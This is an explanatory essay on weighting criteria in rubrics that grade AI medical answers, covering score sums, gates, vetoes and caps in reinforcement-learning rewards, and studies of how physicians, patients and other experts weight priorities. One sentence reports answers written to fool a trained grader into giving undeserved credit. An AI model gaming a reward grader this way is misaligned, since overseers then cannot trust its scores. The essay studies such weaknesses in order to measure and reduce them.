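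*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) proposes a measure of this weakness called failure score retention. It is the largest share of the score that an answer can keep when it fails one core criterion and meets all the others. A criterion is core if a panel of experts endorsed it as necessary. If emergency care were the only core criterion in the chest-pain rubric, retention would be 16/26, or 0.62. If a panel counted unsafe advice as core in WHBench, retention there would be at least 0.93.

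### Why brevity and tone get so few points

The case for giving style and brevity low weights is that an awkward or long-winded answer rarely harms anyone, while a wrong dose can. Many developers build this into their instructions. Gunjal and colleagues require correctness to outweigh style, which they class as "optional". *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, uses a scale from −3 to +3, on which an answer loses 1 point for a poor stylistic choice and 3 for an error that makes it actively harmful. The order is surely right, although it's odd that three poor stylistic choices lose as many points as one harmful error.

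A high weight on brevity would also reward leaving things out, because that is the easiest way to be brief. If F were worth 6 points instead of 1, a calm one-line reply that told the man to see his doctor next week would earn 8 of 31 points.

Models may also do well on minor criteria already. In the study by Ismail and colleagues, three leading models met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. According to *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), a review that discusses the study, more than half of the critical criteria were not met by any model. A developer with those results has little reason to give more points to the trivial criteria.

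The objection is that a warning doesn't help a reader who stops before reaching it. Suppose a third answer, Z, explains everything the physician asked for but doesn't tell the man to call an ambulance until the last of its nine paragraphs. It meets A to E and fails only on brevity, so it scores 25/26, or 0.96, almost twice as much as X. If the man stops reading after the fourth paragraph, Z is no better for him than Y, but the rubric takes off only one point.

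Some rubrics treat length as a problem when it gets in the way of the message. *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which grades conversations between patients and AI assistants, gives its lowest communication mark to replies so wordy that they obscure key information or so short that they seem dismissive. *A cross-sectional comparison of five large language models in answering Chinese-language patient queries* rates safety and accessibility separately, each from 1 to 5. Safety includes giving the necessary warnings and saying when to seek care. Accessibility means that a lay patient can understand the answer and act on it, and raters were not to assume that a longer answer is more accessible.

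A warning criterion can also specify where the warning must appear, as the haemophilia rubric does for the call for help. If criterion A required the advice in the first sentence or two, Z would drop from 0.96 to 0.58.

This bundles separate requirements into one criterion, which *Are We Grading Properly?* counts as a fault because it prevents partial credit. An answer that mentions the ambulance in its fourth sentence would get the same zero for A as one that never mentions it. Z would also still beat X, because Z's other merits are worth more points than the emergency advice.

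Ravichandran and colleagues point out that unnecessary escalation, like failure to escalate, can cause harm or burden the health system. In the chest-pain rubric, needless warnings can lose an answer at most the one point for brevity. Once an answer is too long to earn that point, further warnings don't lower its score.

To give needless warnings a cost, authors need to take off points for emergency advice in cases that don't call for it. The size of that penalty implies a level of risk at which advising emergency care becomes worthwhile. Suppose the advice earns 10 points when the patient needs it and loses $c$ points when the patient doesn't, and all the rubrics have the same positive total. If the chance of an emergency is $p$, the advice raises the expected score when

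$$10p > c(1-p), \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{c}{10+c}$$

If needless referrals carry no penalty, sending everyone to hospital gives the highest expected score. With a penalty of 1, referring patients raises the expected score when more than one in eleven has a real emergency, which means accepting up to ten needless trips for each necessary one. With a penalty of 5, the threshold is one in three. A physician may have no firm view on whether a needless referral deserves −1 or −5, but will probably have one on whether ten needless trips for each necessary one are too many.

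### Gates

Better point values can change how much background information it takes to offset missing advice to call an ambulance, but as long as the score is a sum, enough of it will always do so. A gate prevents this by failing any response that lacks the advice, whatever its other points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, use one to train a model that answers questions about images. Language models write the rubrics and mark each criterion as essential or additional, with a weight from 1 to 3. The grader gives each criterion no credit, half credit or full credit. After some rescaling, the reward is the weighted sum multiplied by a switch:

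$$r = m \times \sum_k w_k s_k$$

Here $w_k$ is a criterion's weight and $s_k$ its score. The switch $m$ is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion, or if it only partly meets two or more of them. Otherwise it is 1. A second switch cancels the reward if the answer has faults such as endless repetition.

The method Yu and colleagues built around this gate beat training on checkable final answers alone by an average of 0.8 to 1.7 points across 15 tests, depending on the training data. The comparison doesn't show how much the gate contributed, because the method also changed how answers were graded and rescaled.

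In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) also train on questions about images but apply the rule to faults. Their rubrics include "pitfalls", such as describing an object that isn't in the picture. A confirmed pitfall removes the credit for a correct final answer and for every positive criterion.

The gate and the veto affect the chest-pain answers differently. Below, the gate requires criterion A, and the veto applies to any answer that declares the pain to be indigestion.

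| Answer | Plain sum | Gate on A | Veto on G |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Y | 0.58 | 0 | 0.58 |
| Y, adding that it is only indigestion | 0.23 | 0 | 0 |

The gate puts X ahead of Y without changing the points. The veto leaves Y first because Y's fault is an omission. A physician who wants a veto to cover omissions has to list the missing advice as a separate fault, as the haemophilia rubric does.

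Gates also throw away information. Under the gate on A, Y gets zero whether or not it tells the man that he only has indigestion, although that false reassurance makes the answer far more dangerous. In training, this can stop learning altogether, because if every answer in a group fails the gate, they all get the same reward and nothing moves the model towards the least bad one.

A cap is a milder option. If an answer without emergency advice can score at most 0.35, Y drops to 0.35 and the version with false reassurance stays at 0.23. X remains ahead at 0.50, as does an answer that meets only A, at 0.38. *PatientAgentBench* gets a similar effect from cumulative levels, where a conversation can reach a higher mark only if it also meets the requirements of every lower one.

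A gate also makes the score depend heavily on one verdict. If the grader mistakenly decides that Y mentions emergency care, Y's score rises from 0.58 to 0.96 under a plain sum, but from 0 to 0.96 under a gate. If the grader overlooks the advice in X, X scores 0.12 under a plain sum and 0 under a gate.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. The grader that Yu and colleagues trained judged 95.0% of criteria correctly, but got every criterion right for only 87.3% of answers. If errors were independent, a grader with 95.0% accuracy would misjudge at least one of five essential criteria about 23% of the time. On answers written to fool it, Yu and colleagues' grader gave undeserved credit in 18.0% of its checks. In V-Rubrics, the grader doesn't see the image, so a mistake in the text of a pitfall can cancel the reward for an answer that describes the picture correctly. Physicians disagree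 too. When pairs of them graded the same 911 items for *JHealthBench-L*, they agreed on about 76%.

The wording of an essential criterion can do even more damage. Hisada and colleagues adapted a real case similar to the invented rubric, in which a user has acute chest pain and one of the 25 criteria gives +9 for telling the user to make an emergency call. The original conversation was Brazilian, and when the case was only translated into Japanese, the criterion still required Brazilian emergency numbers. None of the 54 answers from 18 models met it.

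One of those answers, from Claude Opus 5.5, told the user to call 119, the ambulance number in Japan, and not to drive. It scored 0.51 with the translated rubric and 0.84 with the adapted one. With a gate on the emergency call, all 54 answers would have scored zero with the translated rubric. Six answers that told the user to call an ambulance or go to an emergency department would have scored zero even with the adapted rubric, because they didn't state the number.

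## Do different professions and groups weigh the same things differently?

The criterion that required Brazilian emergency numbers was right in one country but useless in another. Point values could have a similar problem that would be harder to spot, because a +9 looks the same whoever chose it. If physicians care more about warnings than their patients do, rubrics written by physicians will reward warnings more than patients would want.

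To show that weights depend on the author's profession, a study would have to ask different groups to weight the same criteria for the same question. The group averages would have to differ by more than the members of each group differ among themselves. Suppose five physicians give a legal disclaimer 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 points, and five lawyers give it 3, 4, 8, 10 and 10. The physicians average 5 points and the lawyers 7, but two physicians can differ by as much as 8. If every physician had given it 5 points and every lawyer 7, profession would explain the whole difference.

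None of the rubric projects described so far had two professions weight the same criteria. Only physicians set the weights in HealthBench, and the lawyers and finance experts in *PRBench*, who used the scale differently, wrote rubrics for different tasks. The closest evidence comes from health research, where researchers have compared the preferences of patients and clinicians since at least the 1980s. Those studies concern treatments, not chatbot answers, so they can only suggest what a study of rubrics would find.

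### Getting weights from choices

Much of this research infers weights from people's choices instead of asking for them directly. In a discrete choice experiment, people choose between imaginary options that have the same features, called attributes, but at different levels. In *Do patients' preferences prevail in hospital selection?*, for example, patients who had already had surgery chose between hospitals that differed in clinical quality and in other patients' experiences. Researchers assume that people pick the option they value most, apart from some random error, and calculate the weights that best explain the choices.

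For the chest-pain case, physicians would look at pairs of answers and say which is better. The value of an answer is

$$V = \beta_1 x_1 + \beta_2 x_2 + \beta_3 x_3$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the answer has a feature and 0 if it doesn't, and each $\beta$ is that feature's weight. In the usual model, the chance that a physician prefers answer A to answer B is

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(V_A - V_B)}}$$

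If the choices produce weights of 2.4 for emergency advice, 0.6 for warning signs and 0.3 for brevity, emergency advice has four times the weight of warning signs. An answer with only the emergency advice has a value of 2.4, and a brief answer that explains the warning signs has a value of 0.9. The model predicts that physicians prefer the first 82% of the time. Each choice makes the physician look at what an answer lacks, as swing weighting does.

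Researchers comparing two groups have to compare ratios of weights, or use a statistical test that allows for differences in consistency, because people who choose more consistently get larger weights. If lawyers' choices produced weights of 4.8, 1.2 and 0.6, the lawyers would be making the same trade-offs as the physicians but choosing more consistently, preferring the first answer 95% of the time.

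The method also works better for short lists of attributes, because each added attribute multiplies the number of possible combinations. *Patient, Physician, and Caregiver Preferences for Lung Cancer Treatment* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 experiments with 115 attributes in total, or about six each. A typical HealthBench rubric has roughly twice as many criteria.

### Patients and clinicians

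*Do patients and health care providers have discordant preferences* (Harrison, Milbers and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 38 papers that gave patients and health professionals the same discrete choice experiment. Of the 44 results, 28 mixed agreement with disagreement, 12 showed disagreement and 4 showed agreement. There were more results than papers, apparently because some papers compared the groups in more than one way.

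The comparisons were often crude. *Is there concordance between patient and physicians for aspects of treatment* (2016), a poster on the same review, reports that half of the papers only compared the sizes of the two groups' weights. Only three used the Swait–Louviere test, which allows for differences in how consistently each group chose. One of these found agreement, one found disagreement and one found a mixture. Some of the reported disagreement may therefore be due only to one group choosing more consistently than the other.

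Harrison and colleagues also ranked the attributes in 27 of the papers by importance and sorted them into structure (such as staffing), process (how patients receive care) and outcomes (such as survival). Patients ranked process higher than professionals did, and structure and outcomes lower. If this carried over to chatbots, patients might give a clear and considerate answer more points than physicians would. This is a guess, because "process" also includes things that have little to do with tone, such as the number of clinic visits a treatment needs.

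The review doesn't settle whether the differences between groups are larger than the differences within them. In the conference abstract *Is there evidence for concordance between patient and physicians* (2016), Harrison and colleagues point out that the comparisons used group averages and so ignored how much individuals vary.

The two groups also often answered different questions. Patients nearly always chose for themselves. Professionals chose for themselves in 26% of the studies, for their own patients in 24% and for a standardized patient in 21%, and in 11% they predicted what their patients would choose. A physician might accept a risky drug for herself but not recommend it to a frail patient, so her weights would differ between the two tasks even though her values hadn't changed.

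An earlier review by Mühlbacher and Juhnke (2013), *Patient Preferences Versus Physicians' Judgement*, covered 46 studies that used several methods. Most found that patients' preferences differed from physicians' judgments, and for most conditions physicians underestimated how much a treatment's characteristics affected patients' decisions. But misjudging what patients care about is different from having different priorities.

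Physicians sometimes predict patients' choices well, as they did in *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy*. The largest increase in life expectancy had a weight of 0.85 in the physicians' predictions and 0.74 in the patients' own choices, a difference well within the margin of error.

Different groups can also share priorities. In *Preferences for coordinated care for rare diseases*, 512 patients, 271 parents and carers and 186 health professionals all ranked clinical expertise and access to a specialist centre highly, and all ranked the cost of attending appointments last. The groups differed only in how they ranked the factors in between.

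A study has to include several professions from the start to show whether physicians weigh things differently from nurses, or cardiologists from family doctors, because comparing clinicians with patients can't show this. In *Alignment of preferences in the treatment of multiple myeloma*, Fifer, Ho and colleagues (2020) asked patients, carers, physicians and nurses to make choices between two cancer treatments. A rubric study could do the same with pairs of answers.

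### Strokes against bleeds

One older study of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, reports enough detail to compare the gap between the groups with the spread within each. Warfarin, a drug that prevents clots, lowers the risk of stroke by about 68%, but about 1.3% of patients have a major bleed each year, according to trial results cited in *Physicians' perceptions of the benefits and risks of warfarin* (Bungard, Ghali and colleagues, 2001).

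Devereaux, Anderson and colleagues (2001), in *Differences between perspectives of physicians and patients on anticoagulation*, interviewed 63 physicians who treated atrial fibrillation and 61 patients at high risk of it. They asked how many strokes a drug would have to prevent to be worth taking, and how many extra bleeds would be acceptable. The table gives each group's average answers per 100 patients over two years, with standard deviations in brackets. The last column divides the gap between the two averages by the typical spread within the groups.

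| Threshold | Patients | Physicians | Gap ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest strokes warfarin must prevent | 1.8 (1.9) | 2.5 (1.6) | 0.4 |
| Fewest strokes aspirin must prevent | 1.3 (1.3) | 1.6 (1.5) | 0.2 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with warfarin | 17.4 (7.1) | 10.3 (6.1) | 1.1 |
| Most extra bleeds acceptable with aspirin | 14.7 (8.5) | 6.7 (6.2) | 1.1 |

Physicians and patients clearly disagree about bleeding, and the gap between them is slightly larger than the typical spread among individuals. Even so, if the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen physician would accept more bleeds from warfarin than a randomly chosen patient about 22% of the time. On strokes, individuals differ much more than the groups do, and the gap for aspirin could easily be due to chance.

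The disagreement about bleeding also may affect few decisions. A rate of 1.3% a year means about 2.6 major bleeds per 100 patients over two years, far below the average limit in either group. For a patient like those in the trials, both groups could choose warfarin. Their weights would lead to different choices mainly for patients who bleed more easily.

*Japanese Patients' and Physicians' Preferences for Anticoagulant Use in Atrial Fibrillation*, a discrete choice experiment with 152 patients and 164 physicians, also found that the groups differed. Patients gave a disabling stroke 2.6 times the weight of a major bleed outside the skull and 16 times the weight of a less serious one. If a rubric gave the stroke 10 points, the major bleed would get 3.8 and the less serious one 0.6, which is below the smallest weight on a whole-number scale.

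Patients differ widely among themselves too. *The threshold model revisited* deals with people who have had a clot in a vein and may need treatment to prevent another. Most consider a bleed about three quarters as bad as a clot, but some consider the two equally bad, and others would accept 22 bleeds to avoid one clot. The model recommends treatment when the chance of another clot exceeds

$$M = \frac{v \times 0.048}{0.812}$$

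Here $v$ is how bad a bleed is compared with a clot, 0.048 is the risk of bleeding from treatment, and 0.812 is the share of clots that treatment prevents. For most patients, $v$ is 0.75 and the threshold is 4.4%. The threshold rises to 5.9% for patients who consider a bleed as bad as a clot, and falls to 0.3% for those who would accept 22 bleeds to prevent one clot. Using the average patient's weights instead of the average physician's would still misrepresent many patients.

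*Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (2023), a systematic review, found that patients generally valued the benefits of treatment more than physicians did and accepted more risk of side effects. But in one study it covered, physicians were more willing than patients to accept that risk when the survival gain was large. Both groups chose between a standard immunotherapy, with severe side effects in 15% of patients, and a combination with severe side effects in 36%. When the combination extended survival from 9 to 19 months, 70% of physicians chose it but only 45% of patients did. When it added just one month, the groups nearly agreed, with 15% of physicians and 17% of patients choosing it.

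### Knowledge or values?

Specialists may give a warning more points than other people would because they know what happens when it's missing, so the difference isn't necessarily a bias.

A warning's weight should depend on how likely leaving it out is to cause harm and how bad the harm would be. Suppose a kidney specialist thinks leaving out a warning about a painkiller would injure one reader in 50, while a patient guesses one in 1,000. Even if they agree on how bad kidney damage is, the specialist should give the warning 20 times as much weight. If the specialist is right about the risk, averaging the two weights would make the rubric worse.

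*Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects*, a study of breast cancer treatment, notes, however, that although professionals have more information about treatments, patients have private information about their own values and priorities. A specialist can estimate how often a drug causes exhaustion, but has no special authority on how many extra months of life would make the exhaustion worthwhile to a patient.

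Researchers can separate differences in values from differences in factual beliefs by giving everyone the same facts. The protocol *Values and preferences in oral anticoagulation in patients with atrial fibrillation* describes how to do this for strokes and bleeds. Interviewers read the same script to patients and clinicians, show them the same illustrated boards, and ask them to assume the descriptions are accurate. Any difference that remains between patients and clinicians is more likely to come from values. Some clinicians, chosen at random, answer as if they were recommending treatment to a patient, so researchers can measure how much giving advice changes a clinician's answer.

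For a rubric, the relevant facts would be the consequences of an answer failing each criterion. If physicians and patients still disagreed after reading the same estimates of harm, a developer would have to decide whose values should count. When an answer is for a patient asking about their own treatment, there is a strong case for using the patient's values. On a question such as whether chest pain can wait until morning, most of the disagreement may disappear once everyone knows the risk.

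Experience doesn't guarantee sensible numbers either. *What constitutes high risk for venous thromboembolism?* compares five ways to decide which hospital patients need drugs to prevent clots. The risk thresholds they produced differed by a factor of more than ten. Physicians who were asked directly favoured a threshold of at least 5.4%, at which fewer than 4% of patients would get the drugs. According to the study, hospitals would be unlikely to accept so low a rate. The method of questioning can therefore matter as much as the choice of respondents, so comparing professions is useful only if researchers question every group in the same way.

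### Liability and the law

Liability could also make professionals value warnings more highly, because a physician or lawyer may be sued for leaving out a warning but rarely for including an unnecessary one.

The thresholds that Devereaux and colleagues measured fit this explanation. A bleed on warfarin is easy to trace to the prescription, while a stroke in an untreated patient seems to be caused by the disease. But physicians may also dislike causing harm themselves, or remember the bleeds they have treated. Any of these motives could produce the same thresholds, so the thresholds are weak evidence about liability. A direct test would have the same physicians weight the same warnings twice, once for an answer they would be legally responsible for and once for an answer they wouldn't.

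The law clearly does affect which criteria authors write. ClinConsensus, the Chinese benchmark whose criteria all count equally, gives its physicians a list of 73 general criteria to consult when they write a rubric. Some of these come from Chinese law or the Chinese health system:

- warning about the legal risks of prescription drug recommendations
- avoiding words such as "miracle drug", which break advertising law
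- not suggesting drugs that the national regulator hasn't approved
- preferring Chinese guidelines to East Asian ones, and those to Western ones

Although the list includes legal warnings, another of its criteria is that models should not replace useful content with a generic "please consult a physician".

One ClinConsensus case, about a 62-year-old man with high blood pressure who has had chest pain and sweating at night, resembles the invented chest-pain example. Its rubric includes criteria on treating this as an emergency, warning about the risks of prescription drugs and using traceable sources such as Chinese guidelines. Each is worth one thirtieth of the score, so the benchmark can't show how much Chinese physicians value the legal warning compared with an emergency referral. It does show how much of a rubric physicians' own answers cover.

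### What physicians include in their own answers

ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases from 36 specialties, 1,496 written for health professionals and 1,004 for patients and other lay people. Its 141 authors and reviewers were all physicians. Each case and its rubric took one physician 8 to 16 hours to write, and another physician reviewed them.

Zheng and colleagues then asked physicians from top-tier Chinese hospitals to answer 285 randomly chosen cases, and a separate group of physicians graded the answers. On average, an answer met 10.19 of the 30 criteria, or 33.96%. The median was 9, and the middle half of the answers met between 6 and 14.

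Zheng and colleagues rounded this average to 10 and made it the threshold for their main measure. An answer that meets $s$ criteria earns

$$\text{credit} = \frac{\max(0,\ s - 9)}{21}$$

An answer that meets 9 of the 30 criteria earns no credit, while meeting 10 earns 4.8%, 15 earns 28.6% and all 30 earns full credit. Since the physicians' median was 9, at least half of their answers would earn nothing. Zheng and colleagues describe the threshold as a reference point for coverage, not a standard of safe care.

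One possible explanation for the low average is that the rubrics ask for more than physicians consider necessary. An author who spends a day on one case can think of 30 things worth saying, including guideline sources and follow-up plans that a busy colleague would leave out. If so, equal weights exaggerate the importance of many criteria that practising physicians treat as optional.

Or the physicians may have had the right ideas without writing them down. A doctor who writes "urgent ECG and troponin" (a heart tracing and a blood test for heart damage) has obviously considered a heart attack, but may not earn the point for explaining why. Among the AI models' answers, length had almost no overall correlation with the share of criteria met (0.04). After controlling for model and case, Zheng and colleagues found a modest correlation of 0.21 between length and the threshold measure. This suggests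 that longer AI answers cover a little more, but it doesn't show how much physicians left out of their brief notes.

Inexperience is a third possibility. Of the 135 physicians who wrote or graded the answers, 80 were residents, doctors still in specialist training. Zheng and colleagues don't say how many of the residents wrote answers, but if most of the writers were residents, the average may understate what experienced physicians would include.

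The first explanation seems the most likely to account for much of the gap, because two thirds of the criteria is a lot to miss through inexperience or terse writing. A follow-up could settle it by showing the physicians the criteria they missed and asking how many points each deserves. Low weights would mean that the rubric requires too much, while high weights would mean that the physicians forgot something they consider important or thought it too obvious to write.

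It would also help to know which ten criteria the physicians tended to meet. The AI models met 60.2% of the general criteria on communication, disclaimers and safety compliance, but 38.8% of the criteria on the clinical content of the case. If physicians showed the opposite pattern, that would suggest equal weights give the general criteria more importance than physicians do.

The scores of the 11 models that Zheng and colleagues tested aren't directly comparable with the physicians' score, because GPT-5.1 graded the models' answers and physicians graded the physicians'. The models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, and the physicians met 33.96%. On a shared set of model answers, GPT-5.1 marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. One of those groups was mostly residents and the other had none, so seniority affected the grading much less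 than replacing physicians with GPT-5.1 did.

The choice of cases also matters. Before the tests, physicians graded answers from three earlier models and removed the cases with combined scores above 50%. The remaining cases were hard for the models, but not necessarily for physicians.

The stricter grader and the removal of easier cases probably both lowered the models' scores, so a fair comparison might put the models further ahead of the physicians. But that lead would be only in the number of criteria met, which gives naming a guideline the same weight as recognizing a possible heart attack.

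## How much do individual authors disagree on weights?

Whether two professions weigh criteria differently depends partly on how much the members of each disagree with one another. The extent of that disagreement is almost entirely unknown for rubrics, because most rubric sets contain only one number per criterion. HealthBench gives +10 for calling for help in the haemophilia case. Ten other physicians might all have chosen 10, or anything from 5 to 10, and the published rubric would look the same.

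Measuring disagreement requires at least two people to weight the same criteria without seeing each other's numbers. Some projects that used several experts, such as LexRubric and MBABench-2.0, may have collected such weights, but they published only one final number per criterion.

### Agreement about something else

Some agreement figures measure something other than agreement on weights. *PRBench*'s 93.9% is agreement on whether criteria belong on a rubric. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, the experts' weights matched a panel's views only weakly, but the panel rated how necessary each criterion was and didn't assign points.

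Other figures measure agreement on whether an answer meets a criterion. For *Autorubric* (2026), two language models judged the same answers from three AI systems against 931 criteria with weights from 1 to 3. They agreed on 74.2% of verdicts for criteria of weight 1 and about 81% for the others, which may mean that more important criteria are easier to grade. Both models worked from one finished rubric, so these figures can't show whether two people would have chosen the same weights.

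The largest analysis of disagreement among HealthBench's physicians, *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), has the same limit. It uses 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether an answer met one of the 34 consensus criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer judged against one criterion. Because 94.1% of cases had only two graders, most disagreements have no majority.

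Borgohain and Mariathas split the variation in the verdicts into three parts:

- 2.4% comes from some physicians being stricter than others in general
- 15.8% comes from some criteria being harder to meet than others
- 81.8% is left over

They attribute the last part to physicians reacting differently to particular cases and to chance variation in a single physician's judgment. That overstates the disagreement. Their model has no term for the answer, so the 81.8% also includes variation that arises because some answers clearly meet a criterion and others clearly don't. With yes-or-no verdicts, the variance between two judgments of the same case is half the rate at which they differ, or about 0.11 here. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly three fifths of it.

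Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the conversation was ambiguous or left out something relevant, compared with 13.4% where the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. Missing information could also lead to disagreement about weights. A physician who pictures a heavy smoker with chest tightness might give more points to emergency advice than one who pictures a man who has just eaten a large meal.

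But this is only a guess, because Borgohain and Mariathas state that they analysed the verdicts, not the points. Two physicians can agree that an answer explains the warning signs and still disagree about whether that deserves 2 points or 9.

### A second author for the chest-pain rubric

Suppose a second physician weights the six positive criteria for the man with chest tightness. She also gives emergency advice 10 points, but she thinks background matters less for someone going to hospital anyway, and she cares a little more about brevity.

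| Criterion | First author | Share | Second author | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Advises emergency care now | 10 | 38% | 10 | 45% |
| B. Explains warning signs | 5 | 19% | 3 | 14% |
| C. Covers medical history and medicines | 4 | 15% | 2 | 9% |
| D. Says what to do while waiting | 4 | 15% | 3 | 14% |
| E. Has a plain, calm tone | 2 | 8% | 2 | 9% |
| F. Is brief | 1 | 4% | 2 | 9% |

Answer X scores 14/22 (0.64) with her points, and answer Y scores 10/22 (0.45). With the first author's points, Y was ahead, 0.58 to 0.50. The order reverses even though the two authors never differ by more than 2 points on a criterion.

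Researchers can measure disagreement over weights in several ways. These methods work best when each point value is expressed as a share of the rubric's total, because doubling every value would not change an author's priorities.

- The standard deviation is the typical distance between the authors' weights for a criterion and their average.
- The coefficient of variation is the standard deviation divided by the average weight, so a 2-point gap counts for more on a small criterion than on a large one.
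- Kendall's W shows how far the authors rank the criteria in the same order, from 0 (no common order) to 1 (the same order).
- The intraclass correlation is the part of the variation in weights that comes from differences between criteria and not from differences between authors. It's close to 1 when authors agree.

The two physicians differ most in percentage points on emergency advice, where the standard deviation is 4.9 points, small compared with its average share of 42%. Relative to average share, they differ most on brevity, which has a coefficient of variation of 0.57. Kendall's W and the intraclass correlation are both about 0.93, and a common rule of thumb rates an intraclass correlation above 0.90 as excellent.

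So two authors can score as having excellent agreement and still prefer different answers. The intraclass correlation is high mainly because both authors weight emergency advice far above everything else, and without that criterion it would drop to about 0.5. Kendall's W is high because both authors rank the criteria in much the same order, and it ignores how far apart the weights are. The choice between X and Y depends on whether A and F together outweigh B, C and D. The first author gives A and F 11 points against 13 for B, C and D, while the second gives them 12 against 8. A study of author disagreement should therefore also report how often switching authors reverses the order of two real answers.

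### Seventeen specialists and one MRI score

Some of the best evidence on how far clinicians differ comes from an MRI score for children with arthritis. Otobo, Tolend and colleagues (2023), in *Determination of Relative Weightings for Sacroiliac Joint Pathologies*, asked 11 radiologists and 6 rheumatologists to weight the findings in the score. It covers the joints between the spine and the pelvis, with one part for inflammation and one for lasting damage.

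Each expert saw two imaginary patients who differed in only two findings, and said which one had the more severe disease or that they were equal. Software chose the next pair based on the earlier answers and then calculated the weights, so the experts never had to pick a number. An expert needed about 36 comparisons for inflammation and 25 for damage. This produced 17 separate sets of weights for the same items, which the rubric benchmarks lack.

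The intraclass correlation for a single expert was 0.60 for inflammation and 0.73 for damage, which Otobo and colleagues class as moderate. They also give 0.96 and 0.98, but these describe the average of all 17 experts. An average can be very reliable even when the individuals disagree. If one expert's weights have reliability $r$, the average of $k$ experts has

$$r_k = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

With $r$ at 0.60, the average across 17 experts has a reliability of 0.96, and the average across six would have a reliability of 0.90. If rubric authors agreed as well as these specialists did, a rubric developer wouldn't need a large panel to get stable averages.

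Rubric authors may well agree less than these specialists did. Many of the specialists had worked on MRI scoring systems before, and the score already had agreed definitions. Its items are also graded, some from 0 to 8, and everyone accepts that grade 8 is worse than grade 1. That adds agreement that a list of yes-or-no criteria wouldn't have.

Agreement also varied a lot between items. The figure for a single expert was 0.79 for ankylosis, where the bones of the joint fuse, but only 0.17 for fluid in the joint. Otobo and colleagues point out that it's hard to tell whether a little fluid is a sign of disease when nothing else is wrong. Experts who differ on that will give it different weights.

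The experts agreed more closely on the scores their weights gave to 14 real patients than on the weights themselves. The intraclass correlations for the scores were 0.80 for inflammation and 0.83 for damage. Two experts can weight individual findings differently and still reach similar totals. The damage figure is slightly inflated, because five of the patients had no damage and would score zero under any weights. The experts' scores were close for the mildest and most severe cases but varied considerably for patients with mild disease.

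The differences between experts probably reflect more than careless clicking. Before assigning weights, 16 of them had ranked the same 14 patients directly from the grades. Each expert's direct ranking usually matched the ranking implied by their weights, with a median correlation of 0.84 for inflammation and 0.93 for damage. A stricter test would have the same experts repeat the weighting a month later.

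### Eighty-four thesis supervisors

The study closest to AI grading with rubrics concerns university theses. In *AI-Based Thesis Assessment*, Gursahaney, Idrisov and colleagues (2026) surveyed 84 thesis supervisors, mostly in Germany, about the criteria in RubiSCoT, an AI system that marks theses. Its rubric has 35 criteria in five parts, such as the introduction and the research design. Each supervisor divided 100% among the criteria within each part.

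The supervisors' average weights differed from the system's default weights by 4.30 percentage points on average. A typical part has seven criteria, so an equal share would be about 14%, and the gap is nearly a third of that. The gap was largest for "academic positioning" in the introduction, which the system weighted 16 points higher than the supervisors did. The supervisors cared more about how the thesis frames its problem and whether its sources are relevant. The two sets of weights nearly matched on research design, with an average gap of 1.70 points.

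These gaps are between the supervisors' average and the system developers' judgment, so they don't show how much the supervisors differ from one another. An average of 20% for a criterion could mean that everybody chose 20%, or that half chose 5% and half chose 35%. Gursahaney and colleagues calculated the standard deviation and coefficient of variation for every criterion, which would distinguish these cases, but they didn't include either in the paper. They released the survey data, so other researchers could calculate both figures fairly easily.

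The team then tested whether the supervisors' weights would bring the AI's marks closer to human ones. RubiSCoT used several sets of weights to mark 80 theses that supervisors had already marked.

| Weights | Average deviation from human marks |
|---|---|
| System default | 11.18% |
| One average for all supervisors | 11.16% |
| Separate for bachelor's and master's theses | 11.28% |
| Separate for technical and non-technical subjects | 11.07% |
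| Separate for four types of degree | 10.85% |

The best set improved on the default by only 0.33 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .458). Some of the specialized sets are also based on few supervisors, so their averages are unreliable.

Two human supervisors who marked the same thesis differed by only 4.44%. This figure compares their marks, so it doesn't show that they agree on weights. If a thesis is about equally good on every criterion, supervisors with very different priorities will give it much the same mark. Changing the weights also has little effect when an AI gives every criterion a similar score. For example, moving 16 points of weight from a criterion scored 70 to one scored 75 raises the mark by 0.8.

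Gursahaney and colleagues suspect that the AI and the supervisors differ more in how they interpret the criteria and the evidence than in how they weight them. That seems likely, but the test isn't conclusive. The survey was anonymous and the marks came from routine grading at one university, so nobody could check whether a supervisor's own weights predicted their marks.

### What to do when authors disagree

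People who write clinical checklists often discuss their weights until they agree. For *Development of a checklist for evaluating psychiatric reports*, clinicians distributed points among the items, and the research team then discussed the results until it reached a consensus. In *Evaluation of the eOSCE for testing clinical skills*, which describes a practical exam, staff members judged whether a step such as keeping a wound sterile deserved 1, 2 or 3 points, first separately and then together.

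Discussion can reveal a misunderstanding or a disagreement about what the score is for. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* (Higashi, 2010) describes a disagreement about purpose in Japan. Some physicians consider record-keeping largely separate from medical care, while Higashi counts it as part of good care because poor communication causes errors. Rating more carefully would not lead the two sides to the same weight.

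High agreement after a discussion is also weak evidence that people agreed beforehand. In *Development of a personal competency evaluation indicator system for tuberculosis health educators*, 20 experts rated the importance of 63 indicators with an intraclass correlation of 0.86. But this was the second round of a Delphi process, in which experts get feedback between rounds. Some may have changed their ratings for good reasons, and others to fit in with the group. Developers who hold such discussions should keep the first-round ratings.

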